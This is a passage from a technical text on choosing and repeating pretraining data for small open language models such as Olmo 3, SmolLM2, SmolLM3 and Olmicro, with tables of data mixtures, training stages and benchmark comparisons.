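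No mixture can get below the constant $c_i$. A negative coefficient $a_{ij}$ means that a larger share of domain $j$ helps on test $i$. Pages about software development would probably have a strongly negative coefficient for a Python test and a coefficient near zero for a trivia test. Because of the exponential, each extra percentage point of a helpful domain brings a smaller gain than the one before.

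The formula needs at least $m+1$ proxy runs. Chen and colleagues found that about three times that number gave mixtures close to the best they could find, so 24 topics need about 75 runs. Each proxy model has 30 million parameters and trains on 3 billion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, the 75 runs take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, roughly one six-thousandth of the compute used to train Olmo 3 7B.

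Such small models predict surprisingly well how data mixtures will rank when used to train larger models. Chen and colleagues trained proxy models and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the results at the two sizes. With proxy models of only 1 million parameters, the correlation fell to 0.73.

The predictions still contain errors, and an optimiser tends to choose mixtures whose predicted scores are too high. The mixture with the best predicted score did not produce the best 1-billion-parameter models. Adding a penalty for moving far from the natural proportions, in which each domain's share matches its size, gave better results.

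In their largest test, the set of domains changed five times, as it might during a real project, and ended with 64 domains. Recomputing the whole mixture after each change would have taken a lot of compute, so they kept the relative shares of most unchanged domains fixed and recomputed only the rest. The best mixture found this way improved on natural proportions by 12.0% and matched their final performance in about a third of the training steps. Natural proportions are a weak baseline, though, so a developer who chose the mixture by hand would probably get part of this gain too.

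Marin, another fully open model project, has used a similar approach on more data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes its pipeline, Datakit, which starts with 25.25 trillion tokens from 152 open datasets. Datakit removes 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicate text and 14 billion tokens of text that matches benchmark questions. It then sorts every document by topic and quality into 200 buckets, with five quality bands for each of 40 topics. To learn how often to sample from each bucket, the Marin team ran just over 1,000 small training runs, or about five per bucket, which matches the rule of thumb that Ettinger and colleagues give for Olmo 3.

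Including quality in the buckets allows the regression to set the strictness of quality filtering separately for each topic. A mediocre page on a rare subject may be more useful than a polished page on a common one. Held also argues that fairly low-quality text is still useful, because much of the text a model encounters in use is messy. Datakit sets separate quality thresholds for code, prose and mathematics, so it does not penalize code for being unlike prose.

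### How often small trials pick the right corpus

All of this depends on the same data being best for both small and large models. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DataDecide* by training 1,050 models on 25 corpora, with 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds for each combination of corpus and size. The corpora included Dolma, DCLM, C4 and FineWeb-Edu, along with variants that used different filters or left out sources such as code. For each pair of corpora, they checked whether results from the small models correctly predicted which corpus produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, measured by average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

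Models with 150 million parameters picked the better of two corpora about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so a trial at this size takes about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so the small models got about 60 wrong. Many of those mistakes probably did little harm, because pairs with nearly equal scores are the easiest to get wrong. Even at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs on the same corpus was as high as 2 percentage points.

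Another method is to train models of several small sizes on each corpus, fit a curve to their scores and extrapolate it. In principle this could detect a corpus that is worse than its rival at small sizes but better at larger ones, which a ranking at one size cannot do. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none led to better decisions than ranking at one size with the same compute.

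The reliability of small trials depends heavily on the test. ARC and MMLU are predictable with very little compute, HellaSwag needs much more, and SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, was hard to predict at every size. Measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy made several benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval, more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter run.

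Mathematics was the exception, because small trials were close to chance at predicting which corpus would give more correct answers on GSM8K and MATH. They could predict which corpus would make the correct answers more probable, which is what the Olmo 3 method optimises. For mathematics, the method therefore assumes that making correct answers more probable will eventually lead a model to give more of them, and the models in *DataDecide* were too small to check this. That is a good reason to test mathematics data on a partly trained model, as Ben Allal and colleagues did with FineMath.

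Short trials also hide the cost of strict filtering, because they usually end before the model has to repeat any text.

### The Dolma 3 mix

For example, to pretrain Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues at Ai2 collected a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens, called Dolma 3, and drew a mix of 5.9 trillion from it. The last column of the table shows the number of tokens in the mix divided by the number in the pool.

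| Source | Pool (billions of tokens) | Mix (billions of tokens) | Share of mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Code (Stack-Edu) | 137 | 409 | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages (FineMath-3+) | 34.1 | 152 | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Scientific papers with LaTeX | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.04% | 0.7 |

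The mix repeats code and mathematics several times. It leaves out about two thirds of the web pages in the pool and repeats the best of the rest, for a total of 4.5 trillion web tokens. It contains less than one full copy of Wikipedia, despite Wikipedia's good reputation as training text.

The limits on repetition matter most for the small sources. If a run needs $R$ tokens and a domain has $N_j$ unique tokens, allowing at most $k$ passes means that the domain's share cannot exceed

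$$p_j \leq \frac{kN_j}{R}$$

Ettinger and colleagues avoided repeating any domain more than about four to seven times. FineMath-3+ could therefore fill at most 2.3% of the mix at four passes or 4.0% at seven, however helpful it was.

Within the web text, the optimised mixture greatly increased the share of science, mathematics, technology and software development. In 1-billion-parameter models, it lowered bits per byte by 0.056 on average compared with natural proportions. Results got worse on 13 of 54 tests, but never by more than 0.035. For code, the method favoured Python over Java and Markdown, which modestly improved results on nearly all the coding tests.

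The best mixture depends on which tests the developer wants to improve. Ettinger and colleagues showed this by optimising separate mixtures for question answering, mathematics and code, again with 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The scores are in bits per byte.

| Mixture | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
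| Optimised for question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Optimised for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Optimised for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| Final Olmo 3 mixture | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

Every optimised mixture beats natural proportions on all three groups of tests, so the method works. But the final mixture does not look like the best available compromise, because the mathematics mixture beats it on question answering and mathematics and is only slightly worse on code. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the final mixture's weaker scores to trade-offs between abilities, but these cannot fully explain the gap. Another possible reason is that they built the final mixture in three rounds, covering web topics and overall sources, then programming languages, then PDF topics, and froze the earlier choices each time. They also tuned the web topics on DCLM because their own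 web pool was not finished.

### Repeating the best pages

The mixture determines how much text each topic contributes but not which pages to use. DCLM's method keeps every page above a quality threshold and treats them equally. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used quality-aware upsampling, which repeats better pages more often.

Suppose a developer needs 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion. An ordinary filter would take the best quarter of the pool once. With upsampling, the developer might instead take three copies of the best 5% (150 billion tokens) and one copy of the next 10% (100 billion). The average quality is higher, but the model trains on only 150 billion unique tokens instead of 250 billion.

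Olmo 3's version uses a smooth curve. A classifier similar to DCLM's ranks the pages within each of 24 topics, and the pipeline discards the lowest 40%. For a page at quality percentile $x$, written as a number between 0 and 1, the number of copies is

$$f(x) = C(x-0.4)^{p}\,e^{\lambda(x-0.4)} \quad \text{for } x \geq 0.4$$

The parameters $p$ and $\lambda$ control how sharply the curve rises, and $C$ sets its overall height. For each topic, the pipeline searches for values that produce the required number of tokens without using the top 5% of pages more than seven times on average. Ettinger and colleagues had already removed about three quarters of the filtered web documents as duplicates, so most of the repetition in the final mix is deliberate and falls on pages the classifier ranks highly.

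They compared this method with ordinary filters by training 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. To imitate the full run, they shrank the filtered datasets so that each repeated as often as it would if it had to supply 4.51 trillion tokens.

| Selection | Passes over the selected text | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 50% | 1.1 | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
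| Best 30% | 1.8 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Best 10% | 5.6 | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Best 5% | 11.1 | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Quality-aware upsampling | varies with quality | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

Upsampling beats the best ordinary filter in each column by 3%, 12% and 18%. Some of this gain may come from better topic proportions in the upsampled data rather than from upsampling itself. In another experiment with models of the same size, Ettinger and colleagues report 1.022, 0.821 and 0.809 for upsampling without an optimised topic mixture. Against those figures, the advantage shrinks to about 1%, 3% and 8%.

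In the second experiment, combining topic optimisation with upsampling worked better on all three groups than either method alone. The combination gave 0.993, 0.758 and 0.783, compared with 1.005, 0.778 and 0.872 for optimising topics alone.

### How many repeats are too many?

The usual rule, from work by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues first published in 2023, is that a model can go through its data about four times with almost no loss compared with fresh text. Chen and colleagues' summary of that work adds that each further repeat helps less.

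Developers have since treated the number as a guide rather than a hard limit. Ben Allal and colleagues aimed for four to five epochs for most of SmolLM2's datasets, while Ai2 allows up to seven copies of the best web pages, a maximum it chose by experiment. Repeating a few excellent pages seven times among mostly fresh text involves less repetition than repeating a whole corpus seven times. The right limit may also depend on the goal. In the filtering experiment above, the best 5% of pages, repeated 11 times, gave the worst result of any selection on question answering but the best of any ordinary filter on mathematics.

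Chen and colleagues also found that as they raised the limit from two passes to no limit, the share of pages about software development rose steadily and the share of literature fell. This suggests that literature had a larger share under tight limits mainly because the more useful text had run out. A longer training run shifts the mixture in the same way as a tighter limit.

SmolLM2 made about 3.2 passes through FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens, in its first 8 trillion tokens of training. Web text made up 90% of the mixture for the first 6 trillion tokens, and FineWeb-Edu supplied 60% of that, or 3.24 trillion tokens. Web text fell to 75% for the next 2 trillion, and FineWeb-Edu's 60% share added another 0.9 trillion, for a total of 4.14 trillion. The table applies the same calculation to other datasets, using the proportions that Ben Allal and colleagues report.

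| Dataset | Unique tokens | Tokens used | Passes | Part of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3T | 4.14T | 3.2 | first 8T |
| DCLM | 3.8T | 2.76T | 0.7 | first 8T |
| StarCoderData | 250B | 1.0T | 4.0 | first 8T |
| OpenWebMath | 12B | 100B | 8.3 | 6T to 8T |
| FineMath-4+ and the larger filtered InfiMM-WebMath set | 30B | 139B | 4.6 | 10T to 11T |

SmolLM2's training repeated OpenWebMath well past the intended limit in a single stage. If web text made up about 70% of the mixture between 8 and 10 trillion tokens, the model would have made nearly four passes over FineWeb-Edu and about one over DCLM by the end of training. It would have trained on almost 9 trillion tokens of web text drawn from 5.1 trillion unique tokens.

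### SmolLM2's four stages

Scarce data is one reason to change the mixture during training. A small mathematics dataset that would be a tiny share of 11 trillion tokens can make up several per cent of the last trillion.

Ben Allal and colleagues tested SmolLM2 at the end of each training stage and used the results to choose the data mixture for the next stage. The scores are averages over groups of tests.

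| Stage | Mixture | Knowledge and reasoning | Mathematics | Code | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0 to 6T) | 90% web, 10% code | 55.5 | 3.2 | 8.9 | 31.5 |
| 2 (6T to 8T) | 75% web, 20% code, 5% mathematics | 56.8 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 31.3 |
| 3 (8T to 10T) | about 10% mathematics, the rest web and code | 57.5 | 7.3 | 16.8 | 34.7 |
| 4 (10T to 11T) | 58% web, 24% code, 14% mathematics, 4% synthetic text | 60.2 | 22.1 | 23.2 | 36.1 |

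The team left mathematics out of stage 1 because the available datasets were so small. In stage 2, OpenWebMath made up 5% of the mixture and had hardly any effect, so the team decided it needed larger and better mathematics data. In stage 3, it added InfiMM-WebMath and replaced StarCoderData with Stack-Edu for most programming languages. It also reversed the balance of web text to 40% FineWeb-Edu and 60% DCLM, because this slightly improved results on multiple-choice MMLU questions in short experiments at that point. The loss jumped during this stage, and the team never found the cause. Skipping the data around the jump did not help, but most scores had recovered by the end of the stage.

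Stage 4 added the best mathematics data, including FineMath-4+. This stage covered about 9% of the training tokens but produced 14.8 of the 18.9 points that the model gained in mathematics after stage 1.

The learning rate also changed in stage 4. After a brief warm-up, it had stayed constant for the first 10 trillion tokens, then fell steadily to zero in this stage. A high learning rate helps a model learn quickly, but each batch moves the parameters so far that they keep overshooting their best values. Lowering the rate, which is called annealing, lets them settle, and scores usually rise even if the training data stays the same. The jump in mathematics scores therefore combines the effects of better data, a larger share of mathematics and annealing.

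The other columns help a little to separate these effects. Code improved by 6.2 points in stage 3, at a constant learning rate, and by 6.5 points in stage 4. Better data can evidently raise scores without annealing, although stage 3 was also twice as long. Knowledge and reasoning gained 2.8 points in stage 4, more than in stages 2 and 3 combined, even though the mixture contained a smaller share of web text. Annealing probably explains most of that gain.

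### SmolLM3 starts mathematics earlier

Hugging Face planned SmolLM3's training stages in advance, after testing mixtures on 3-billion-parameter models trained on 50 to 100 billion tokens. The web share in each stage includes non-English text, which makes up 12% of the whole mixture.

| Stage | Web | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0 to 8T) | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| 2 (8T to 10T) | 75% | 15% | 10% |
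| 3 (10T to 11.1T) | 63% | 24% | 13% |

SmolLM3's last stage is close to SmolLM2's, and the learning rate again falls to zero over the last tenth of training. The main change is at the start, when SmolLM3's mixture included 3% mathematics, or about 240 billion tokens over the first stage. The two mathematics datasets used in that stage, FineMath-3+ and the similarly filtered part of InfiMM-WebMath, contain about 54 billion unique tokens in total, so the model went through them more than four times before the second stage began. Hugging Face then added FineMath-4+ and MegaMath, and later added problems with worked reasoning. Mathematics made up about 5% of SmolLM3's pretraining overall, compared with about 4% of SmolLM2's.

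After pretraining, SmolLM3 trained on another 100 billion tokens to handle longer texts. It then made four passes over 35 billion tokens of reasoning traces, which are step-by-step solutions written by other models, for a total of 140 billion tokens. Hugging Face calls both steps midtraining, whereas Ai2 uses the word for the annealing stage in which it introduces specialised data.

### Olmo 3's midtraining

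Ai2 separates general pretraining from specialised data more sharply than Hugging Face does. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer pairs and similar task data out of Olmo 3's pretraining, partly because there was too little of it and partly because it raises test scores so much that it would hide the effects of other data. They put it into Dolmino, a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens:

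- 27% web pages, mostly from the highest-quality bands
- 20% code, half of it rewritten Python
- 19% synthetic mathematics
- 14% synthetic questions and answers
- 8% reasoning traces
- 6% instructions and responses
- 5% academic PDFs.

Well over half of the mix is synthetic, and much of that came from larger models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 and several OpenAI models.

The team chose datasets for the mixture by running "microanneals", which are short annealing tests like the ones behind FineMath. A typical microanneal used 10 billion tokens, half from the dataset under test and half from the web, and the team compared it with an otherwise identical run on web text alone. For mathematics, the team tested 25 sources in 80 microanneals and kept five. It then tested promising combinations in full 100-billion-token runs. The average mathematics score rose from 47.4 with the first combination to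 57.1 with the fifth, and the code score rose from 23.4 to 27.7.

The final mix had a large effect on Olmo 3 7B. The table shows scores for groups of tests from Ai2's own evaluation suite, with a separate row for MMLU.

| Tests | After pretraining | After midtraining | After training on long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.5 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Code | 19.8 | 31.9 | 30.6 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
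| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Open answers and common sense | 68.5 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| MMLU | 62.3 | 66.9 | 66.9 |

Midtraining used less than 2% of Olmo 3's training tokens and raised its mathematics score by 36 points. Scores on the other groups of benchmarks rose by 3 to 12 points. The next stage, which taught the model to handle longer texts, lowered its mathematics score by 5 points, although two thirds of that stage's data came from the midtraining mix. Conversely, training SmolLM3 on reasoning traces weakened its ability to handle long texts. Hugging Face repaired this by averaging the parameters of the final model with those of an earlier checkpoint.

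Some of the gain in mathematics comes from data that closely resembles the tests. Ettinger and colleagues made TinyMATH, one of the Dolmino datasets, by generating 100 new problems from each of the MATH benchmark's 7,500 training problems. In a microanneal, about 1.1 billion tokens of this data raised the MATH score by 13 points. FineMath-4+, which consists of ordinary web pages, raised it by about 8 points with six times as many tokens. TinyMATH gives the model extensive practice on the same kinds of problem as the test, though it does not copy the test questions, so a higher MATH score may overstate the model's general improvement in mathematics.

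The team also used Qwen3 to rewrite FineMath-4+. Training on the rewritten version raised the MATH score by 18.5 points, more than twice the gain from the original pages, with fewer tokens.

### New data or a falling learning rate?

The before-and-after scores for Olmo 3 can't separate the effect of the data from that of the learning rate, because both changed together, as in SmolLM2's last stage. Ettinger and colleagues also ran full-length midtraining on two deliberately lopsided mixtures, one without mathematics, code and reasoning traces and the other without question-and-answer and instruction data. These runs come close to separating the two effects.

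| Midtraining data | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice, other subjects | Open answers and common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mathematics, code and reasoning traces | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Without questions, answers and instructions | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

Annealing without specialised data left the mathematics score at 27.5, about 30 points below the final mix. The final Olmo 3 7B run scored 23.5 before midtraining. The experiments may have started from an earlier checkpoint, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a falling learning rate by itself adds only a few points in mathematics and that nearly all of the improvement depends on the data.

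The same seems to be true of general knowledge questions. The mixture without question-and-answer data scored 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science, slightly below the 71.9 that Olmo 3 7B reached before midtraining. There was also a trade-off, since the mixture that did best in mathematics and code scored 7 to 8 points lower than the final mix on the other two groups.

The microanneals support the same conclusion on a smaller scale. In one comparison, two models each trained on 5 billion tokens with a falling learning rate. The one trained only on web text scored 18.4 on GSM8K and 7.9 on HumanEval. The one with some synthetic reasoning data in its mixture scored 26.8 and 19.5, but its MMLU score was lower, at 53.7 compared with 55.2.

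None of these experiments tests the specialised data at a constant learning rate. They show that annealing improves mathematics little without that data, but the data might also help much less without annealing. The closest test is SmolLM2's third stage, where training on 2 trillion tokens, about 10% of them mathematics, at a constant learning rate raised the mathematics score by only 3.6 points. However, the datasets were worse than those in stage 4, so the small gain could be due to the data rather than the constant learning rate.

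By contrast, Ettinger and colleagues dropped their carefully chosen pretraining topic proportions for midtraining, because applying them to Dolmino's web pages gave results no better than natural proportions did.

### One stage for the smallest models

The two smaller versions of SmolLM2, with 135 million and 360 million parameters, did better when trained on a single mixture throughout. Ben Allal and colleagues included Stack-Edu, FineMath, InfiMM-WebMath and Cosmopedia from the start. They also filtered DCLM more strictly, using the FineWeb-Edu classifier to remove pages graded 0 and reduce the number graded 1 or 2. The learning rate still fell to zero, but over the last fifth of training instead of the last tenth.

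Shorter training runs, of 2 trillion and 4 trillion tokens, probably explain much of this. Five passes over FineMath-4+ would fill about 2.4% of a 2-trillion-token run, compared with 0.4% of an 11-trillion-token run, so there is less need to save it for the end. The smaller models also needed only about 1.5% and 8% as much training compute as the 1.7-billion-parameter version, which let the team test mixtures at the full training length instead of correcting the mixture during the run. Ben Allal and colleagues do not give scores for a multi-stage alternative, so the size of the benefit from using a single stage is unclear.

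## Direct comparisons with models trained on more tokens

Hugging Face and Ai2 have both tested their finished models against others trained on more tokens. The table lists the main comparisons between small models, with token budgets in trillions. OLMo 2 1B is an Ai2 model from 2025.

| Model with fewer tokens | Tokens | Rival | Rival's tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18 | 1.6 |
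| SmolLM3 3B | 11.2 | Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 1.6 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 11.2 | Qwen3-4B | 36 | 3.2 |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 5.27 | SmolLM3 3B | 11.2 | 2.1 |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 5.27 | Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 3.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18 | 4.5 |

In every row, the developer of the model trained on fewer tokens ran the tests and chose the benchmarks, prompts and rival models, so the results could favour its own model. Still, both organisations published results in which their models lost by wide margins. Running every model through the same program also avoids the common problem of two developers getting different scores for the same model because they used different prompts. Ai2's tests are a partial outside check on SmolLM3 and Qwen2.5-3B, since Ai2 built neither.

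### SmolLM2 against Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B

Hugging Face released the first SmolLM models in July 2024. It reported that the largest, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, outperformed Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, which was trained on 7 trillion. Hugging Face later trained SmolLM2 on 11 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, so the ratio of Alibaba's training tokens to Hugging Face's fell from 7 to about 1.6.

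Ben Allal and colleagues tested the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 base models with lighteval, Hugging Face's evaluation software. The prompts included five solved examples for each GSM8K problem, four for each MATH problem, and none for the other tests unless stated. Natural Questions consists of factual questions that people typed into Google.

| Test | SmolLM2 1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
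|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 68.7 | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| ARC | 60.5 | 58.5 | 49.2 |
| PIQA | 77.6 | 76.1 | 74.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.6 | 34.1 | 41.2 |
| WinoGrande | 59.4 | 59.3 | 57.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 42.2 | 40.0 | 38.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.4 | 13.7 | 11.7 |
| Natural Questions | 8.7 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| TriviaQA | 36.7 | 20.9 | 28.1 |
| GSM8K | 31.1 | 61.7 | 7.6 |
| MATH | 11.6 | 34.3 | 3.3 |
| HumanEval | 22.6 | 37.2 | 18.9 |

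SmolLM2 beats Qwen2.5-1.5B on eight of the twelve tests, but most of its leads are small. It leads by only 1.5 to 2.3 points on HellaSwag, ARC, PIQA and OpenBookQA, and the two models are level on WinoGrande. Its large leads, 9.5 points on CommonsenseQA and 15.8 on TriviaQA, make up about two thirds of its combined lead on the nine tests outside mathematics and code.

Llama 3.2 1B also beats Qwen2.5-1.5B on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA, by about 7 points each, although it is smaller and was trained on half as many tokens. Part of SmolLM2's lead over Qwen on these tests therefore probably comes from a weakness in Qwen rather than from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM.

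Hugging Face adjusted SmolLM2's data mixture during training in response to benchmark scores, so the three tests it did not monitor (MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and Natural Questions) are better evidence. SmolLM2 leads Qwen on MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA, although Qwen's tuned version is ahead on MMLU-Pro. SmolLM2 trails by 1.8 points on Natural Questions, which is surprising given its lead on TriviaQA, because both tests depend heavily on remembering facts.

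Qwen is far ahead of SmolLM2 in mathematics and code. It solves about 62% of GSM8K problems, while SmolLM2 solves 31%. Its MATH score is almost three times as high, and it solves 61 of the 164 HumanEval problems to SmolLM2's 37. These gaps are large enough to reverse the overall ranking. Averaged over all twelve tests, Qwen scores 42.7, SmolLM2 40.2 and Llama 33.2.

SmolLM2's smaller token budget is also only a small handicap. The model has 13% more parameters than Qwen2.5-1.5B, and by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, this should slightly more than make up for training on 7 trillion fewer tokens when both budgets are so large. If the two developers had used identical data, SmolLM2 should have performed about as well or slightly better. The size of the token budget therefore doesn't explain its deficit in mathematics and code.

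SmolLM2 beats Llama 3.2 1B on every test, but it is larger and was trained on more tokens, so the result doesn't show a model winning with less text. Meta also made Llama 3.2 1B by pruning an 8-billion-parameter model instead of starting from scratch.

Ben Allal and colleagues then tuned SmolLM2 to follow instructions and compared it with Alibaba's and Meta's own instruction-tuned models. The differences in mathematics and code were much changed from the first comparison.

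| Test | SmolLM2 base | SmolLM2 tuned | Qwen2.5 base | Qwen2.5 tuned | Llama 3.2 base | Llama 3.2 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.1 | 48.8 | 61.7 | 63.3 | 7.6 | 37.4 |
| MATH | 11.6 | 21.0 | 34.3 | 19.6 | 3.3 | 19.5 |
| HumanEval | 22.6 | 28.1 | 37.2 | 30.5 | 18.9 | 33.5 |

The result showing SmolLM2 overtaking Qwen on MATH is doubtful. Qwen's MATH score falls by almost 15 points after tuning, while its GSM8K score rises slightly. It would be odd for tuning to harm one kind of mathematical ability this much and leave the other intact. More likely, the prompt was a poor fit for the tuned model, or the scoring software failed to recognise many of its answers.

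After tuning, Llama's GSM8K score rises fivefold, and its HumanEval score goes from below SmolLM2's to 5 points above it. Llama's base scores evidently predicted its performance after tuning poorly.

Outside mathematics and code, the tuned SmolLM2 and Qwen models each lead on some tests. SmolLM2 scores 56.7 to Qwen's 47.4 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit. It also keeps its leads on ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA. Qwen is ahead on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (35.3 to 32.2), on a test of rewriting text (46.9 to 44.9) and on MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10 (6.52 to 6.13). Across all eleven tests in this comparison, SmolLM2 wins five and Qwen six.

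### SmolLM3 and the win rate

Hugging Face summarised the SmolLM3 base model's results as a win rate over twelve tests. Eight cover knowledge and common sense: HellaSwag, ARC, WinoGrande, CommonsenseQA, PIQA, OpenBookQA, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The other four are GSM8K, MATH, and stricter versions of the HumanEval and MBPP coding tests.

Hugging Face gives no formula, but a win rate usually means the share of head-to-head contests that a model wins. If $M$ models take $T$ tests and model $i$ scores $s_{it}$ on test $t$, its win rate is

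$$W_i = \frac{1}{T(M-1)}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[s_{it}>s_{jt}]$$

The term in the sum equals 1 when model $i$ beats model $j$ on test $t$, and 0 otherwise. Dividing the number of wins by the number of contests, $T(M-1)$, gives the share of contests won.

A win by a tenth of a point therefore counts as much as a win by 30 points. In the SmolLM2 comparison, applying the formula to the twelve base scores above gives SmolLM2 a win rate of 83%, Qwen2.5-1.5B 58% and Llama 3.2 1B 8%, although Qwen has the highest average. SmolLM3's test list could produce a similar result, because a model with narrow leads in knowledge and common sense can win two thirds of the comparisons while losing heavily in mathematics and code.

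The win rate also depends on which models the developer includes in the comparison. Adding a weak model raises the win rate of most of the others, even though their abilities have not changed.

By this measure, Hugging Face reports that SmolLM3 consistently beats the other 3-billion-parameter models, including Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, and is competitive with Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma 3 4B. It comes first or second on HellaSwag, ARC and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages. In mathematics and coding, Hugging Face calls SmolLM3 competitive only within the 3-billion-parameter class, so Qwen3-4B presumably keeps its lead in both.

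Hugging Face found that Qwen3-4B also generally scored highest after tuning, both when the models answered directly and when they wrote out their reasoning first. It argues that SmolLM3 comes close while using less compute. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters to Qwen3-4B's 4 billion, so it needs about a quarter fewer operations per token.

Whether a model writes out its reasoning before answering can affect its score more than which model is used. Writing out its reasoning raised SmolLM3's score from 9.3% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. Its score also rose from 15.2% to 30.0% on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, and from 35.7% to 41.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Comparing one model's scores with reasoning to another's scores without it would therefore be misleading.

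SmolLM3 beat Qwen2.5-3B, a model of about the same size, which suggests that it used its training text more efficiently. It also matched Gemma 3 4B, but Google trained that model on only about 4 trillion tokens, far fewer than SmolLM3 had, and used a larger model as its teacher. The match is therefore no evidence that a small model can perform as well with fewer training tokens.

### Olmicro 2.7B against SmolLM3

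The comparison between Olmicro and SmolLM3 is in some ways the cleanest, because the two models are close in size, both are fully open, and Ai2 ran its OlmoBaseEval suite on Olmicro and 37 other base models. The suite groups its tests into five clusters: multiple-choice questions on science, multiple-choice questions on other subjects, open answers, mathematics and code. The overall score is the plain average of the five cluster scores.

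Ai2 reports a score of 56.5 for Olmicro 2.7B, trained on 5.27 trillion tokens, and 56.7 for SmolLM3, trained on 11.2 trillion. Park's *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean summary of Ai2's technical report, gives 56.6 and 56.9. SmolLM3 leads by at most 0.3 points in either source.

Mathematics and code make up two fifths of this OlmoBaseEval average, compared with a third of the tests behind SmolLM3's win rate and a quarter of those in SmolLM2's base comparison. Weakness in these subjects therefore lowers a model's result more on OlmoBaseEval than in either of Hugging Face's comparisons.

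Olmicro is slightly ahead in the cluster of tests with open answers. Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026), a Japanese article on the release, gives 68.6 for Olmicro, 67.8 for SmolLM3 and 64.5 for Qwen2.5-3B. The cluster includes reading tests such as SQuAD and DROP, which requires a model to find numbers in a passage and compare or add them.

These figures and the overall averages imply that the remaining four clusters average about 53.5 for Olmicro and 53.9 for SmolLM3. Olmicro's deficit of about half a point on those clusters offsets its small lead in open answers. Larger differences could still cancel out within the four-cluster average, such as a lead on science questions and a deficit in code.

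Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts that a model with Olmicro's 2.7 billion parameters and 5.27 trillion training tokens should have a loss about 7% higher than one with 3 billion parameters and 11.2 trillion tokens, excluding the unavoidable part of the loss. Olmicro's tie is therefore a stronger result than SmolLM2's small leads over Qwen2.5-1.5B. Better data may explain the tie, but so may Olmicro's recurrent layers.

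Ai2's results across model sizes are another way to judge the tie. The average score rises from 27.4 for the 275-million-parameter Olmicro to 56.5 for the largest, with 2.7 billion parameters, or roughly 9 points for every doubling in size. Pretraining tokens rise in proportion to size, so both contribute to this increase. At the same rate, a 3-billion-parameter Olmicro trained on just under 6 trillion tokens would score about 1.3 points more than the largest model, enough to pass SmolLM3. This is a short extrapolation, and a line Ai2 fitted to its four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points.

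Olmicro is again weak in mathematics and code. According to Park, it trails both Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon-H1 3B in these subjects. Falcon-H1 is a family of open-weight models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

Qwen2.5-3B outperformed Olmicro after training on more than three times as many tokens, but Falcon-H1's results make the token count a less convincing explanation for that lead. Ai2 estimated the training compute of the models that had no teacher and whose token counts are public. Among those that used a similar amount of compute to Olmicro, only Falcon-H1 scored higher overall. Models of similar size and compute must have had similar numbers of training tokens, so if Ai2's comparison refers to the 3-billion-parameter Falcon, a shortage of tokens cannot explain Olmicro's deficit against it in mathematics and code.

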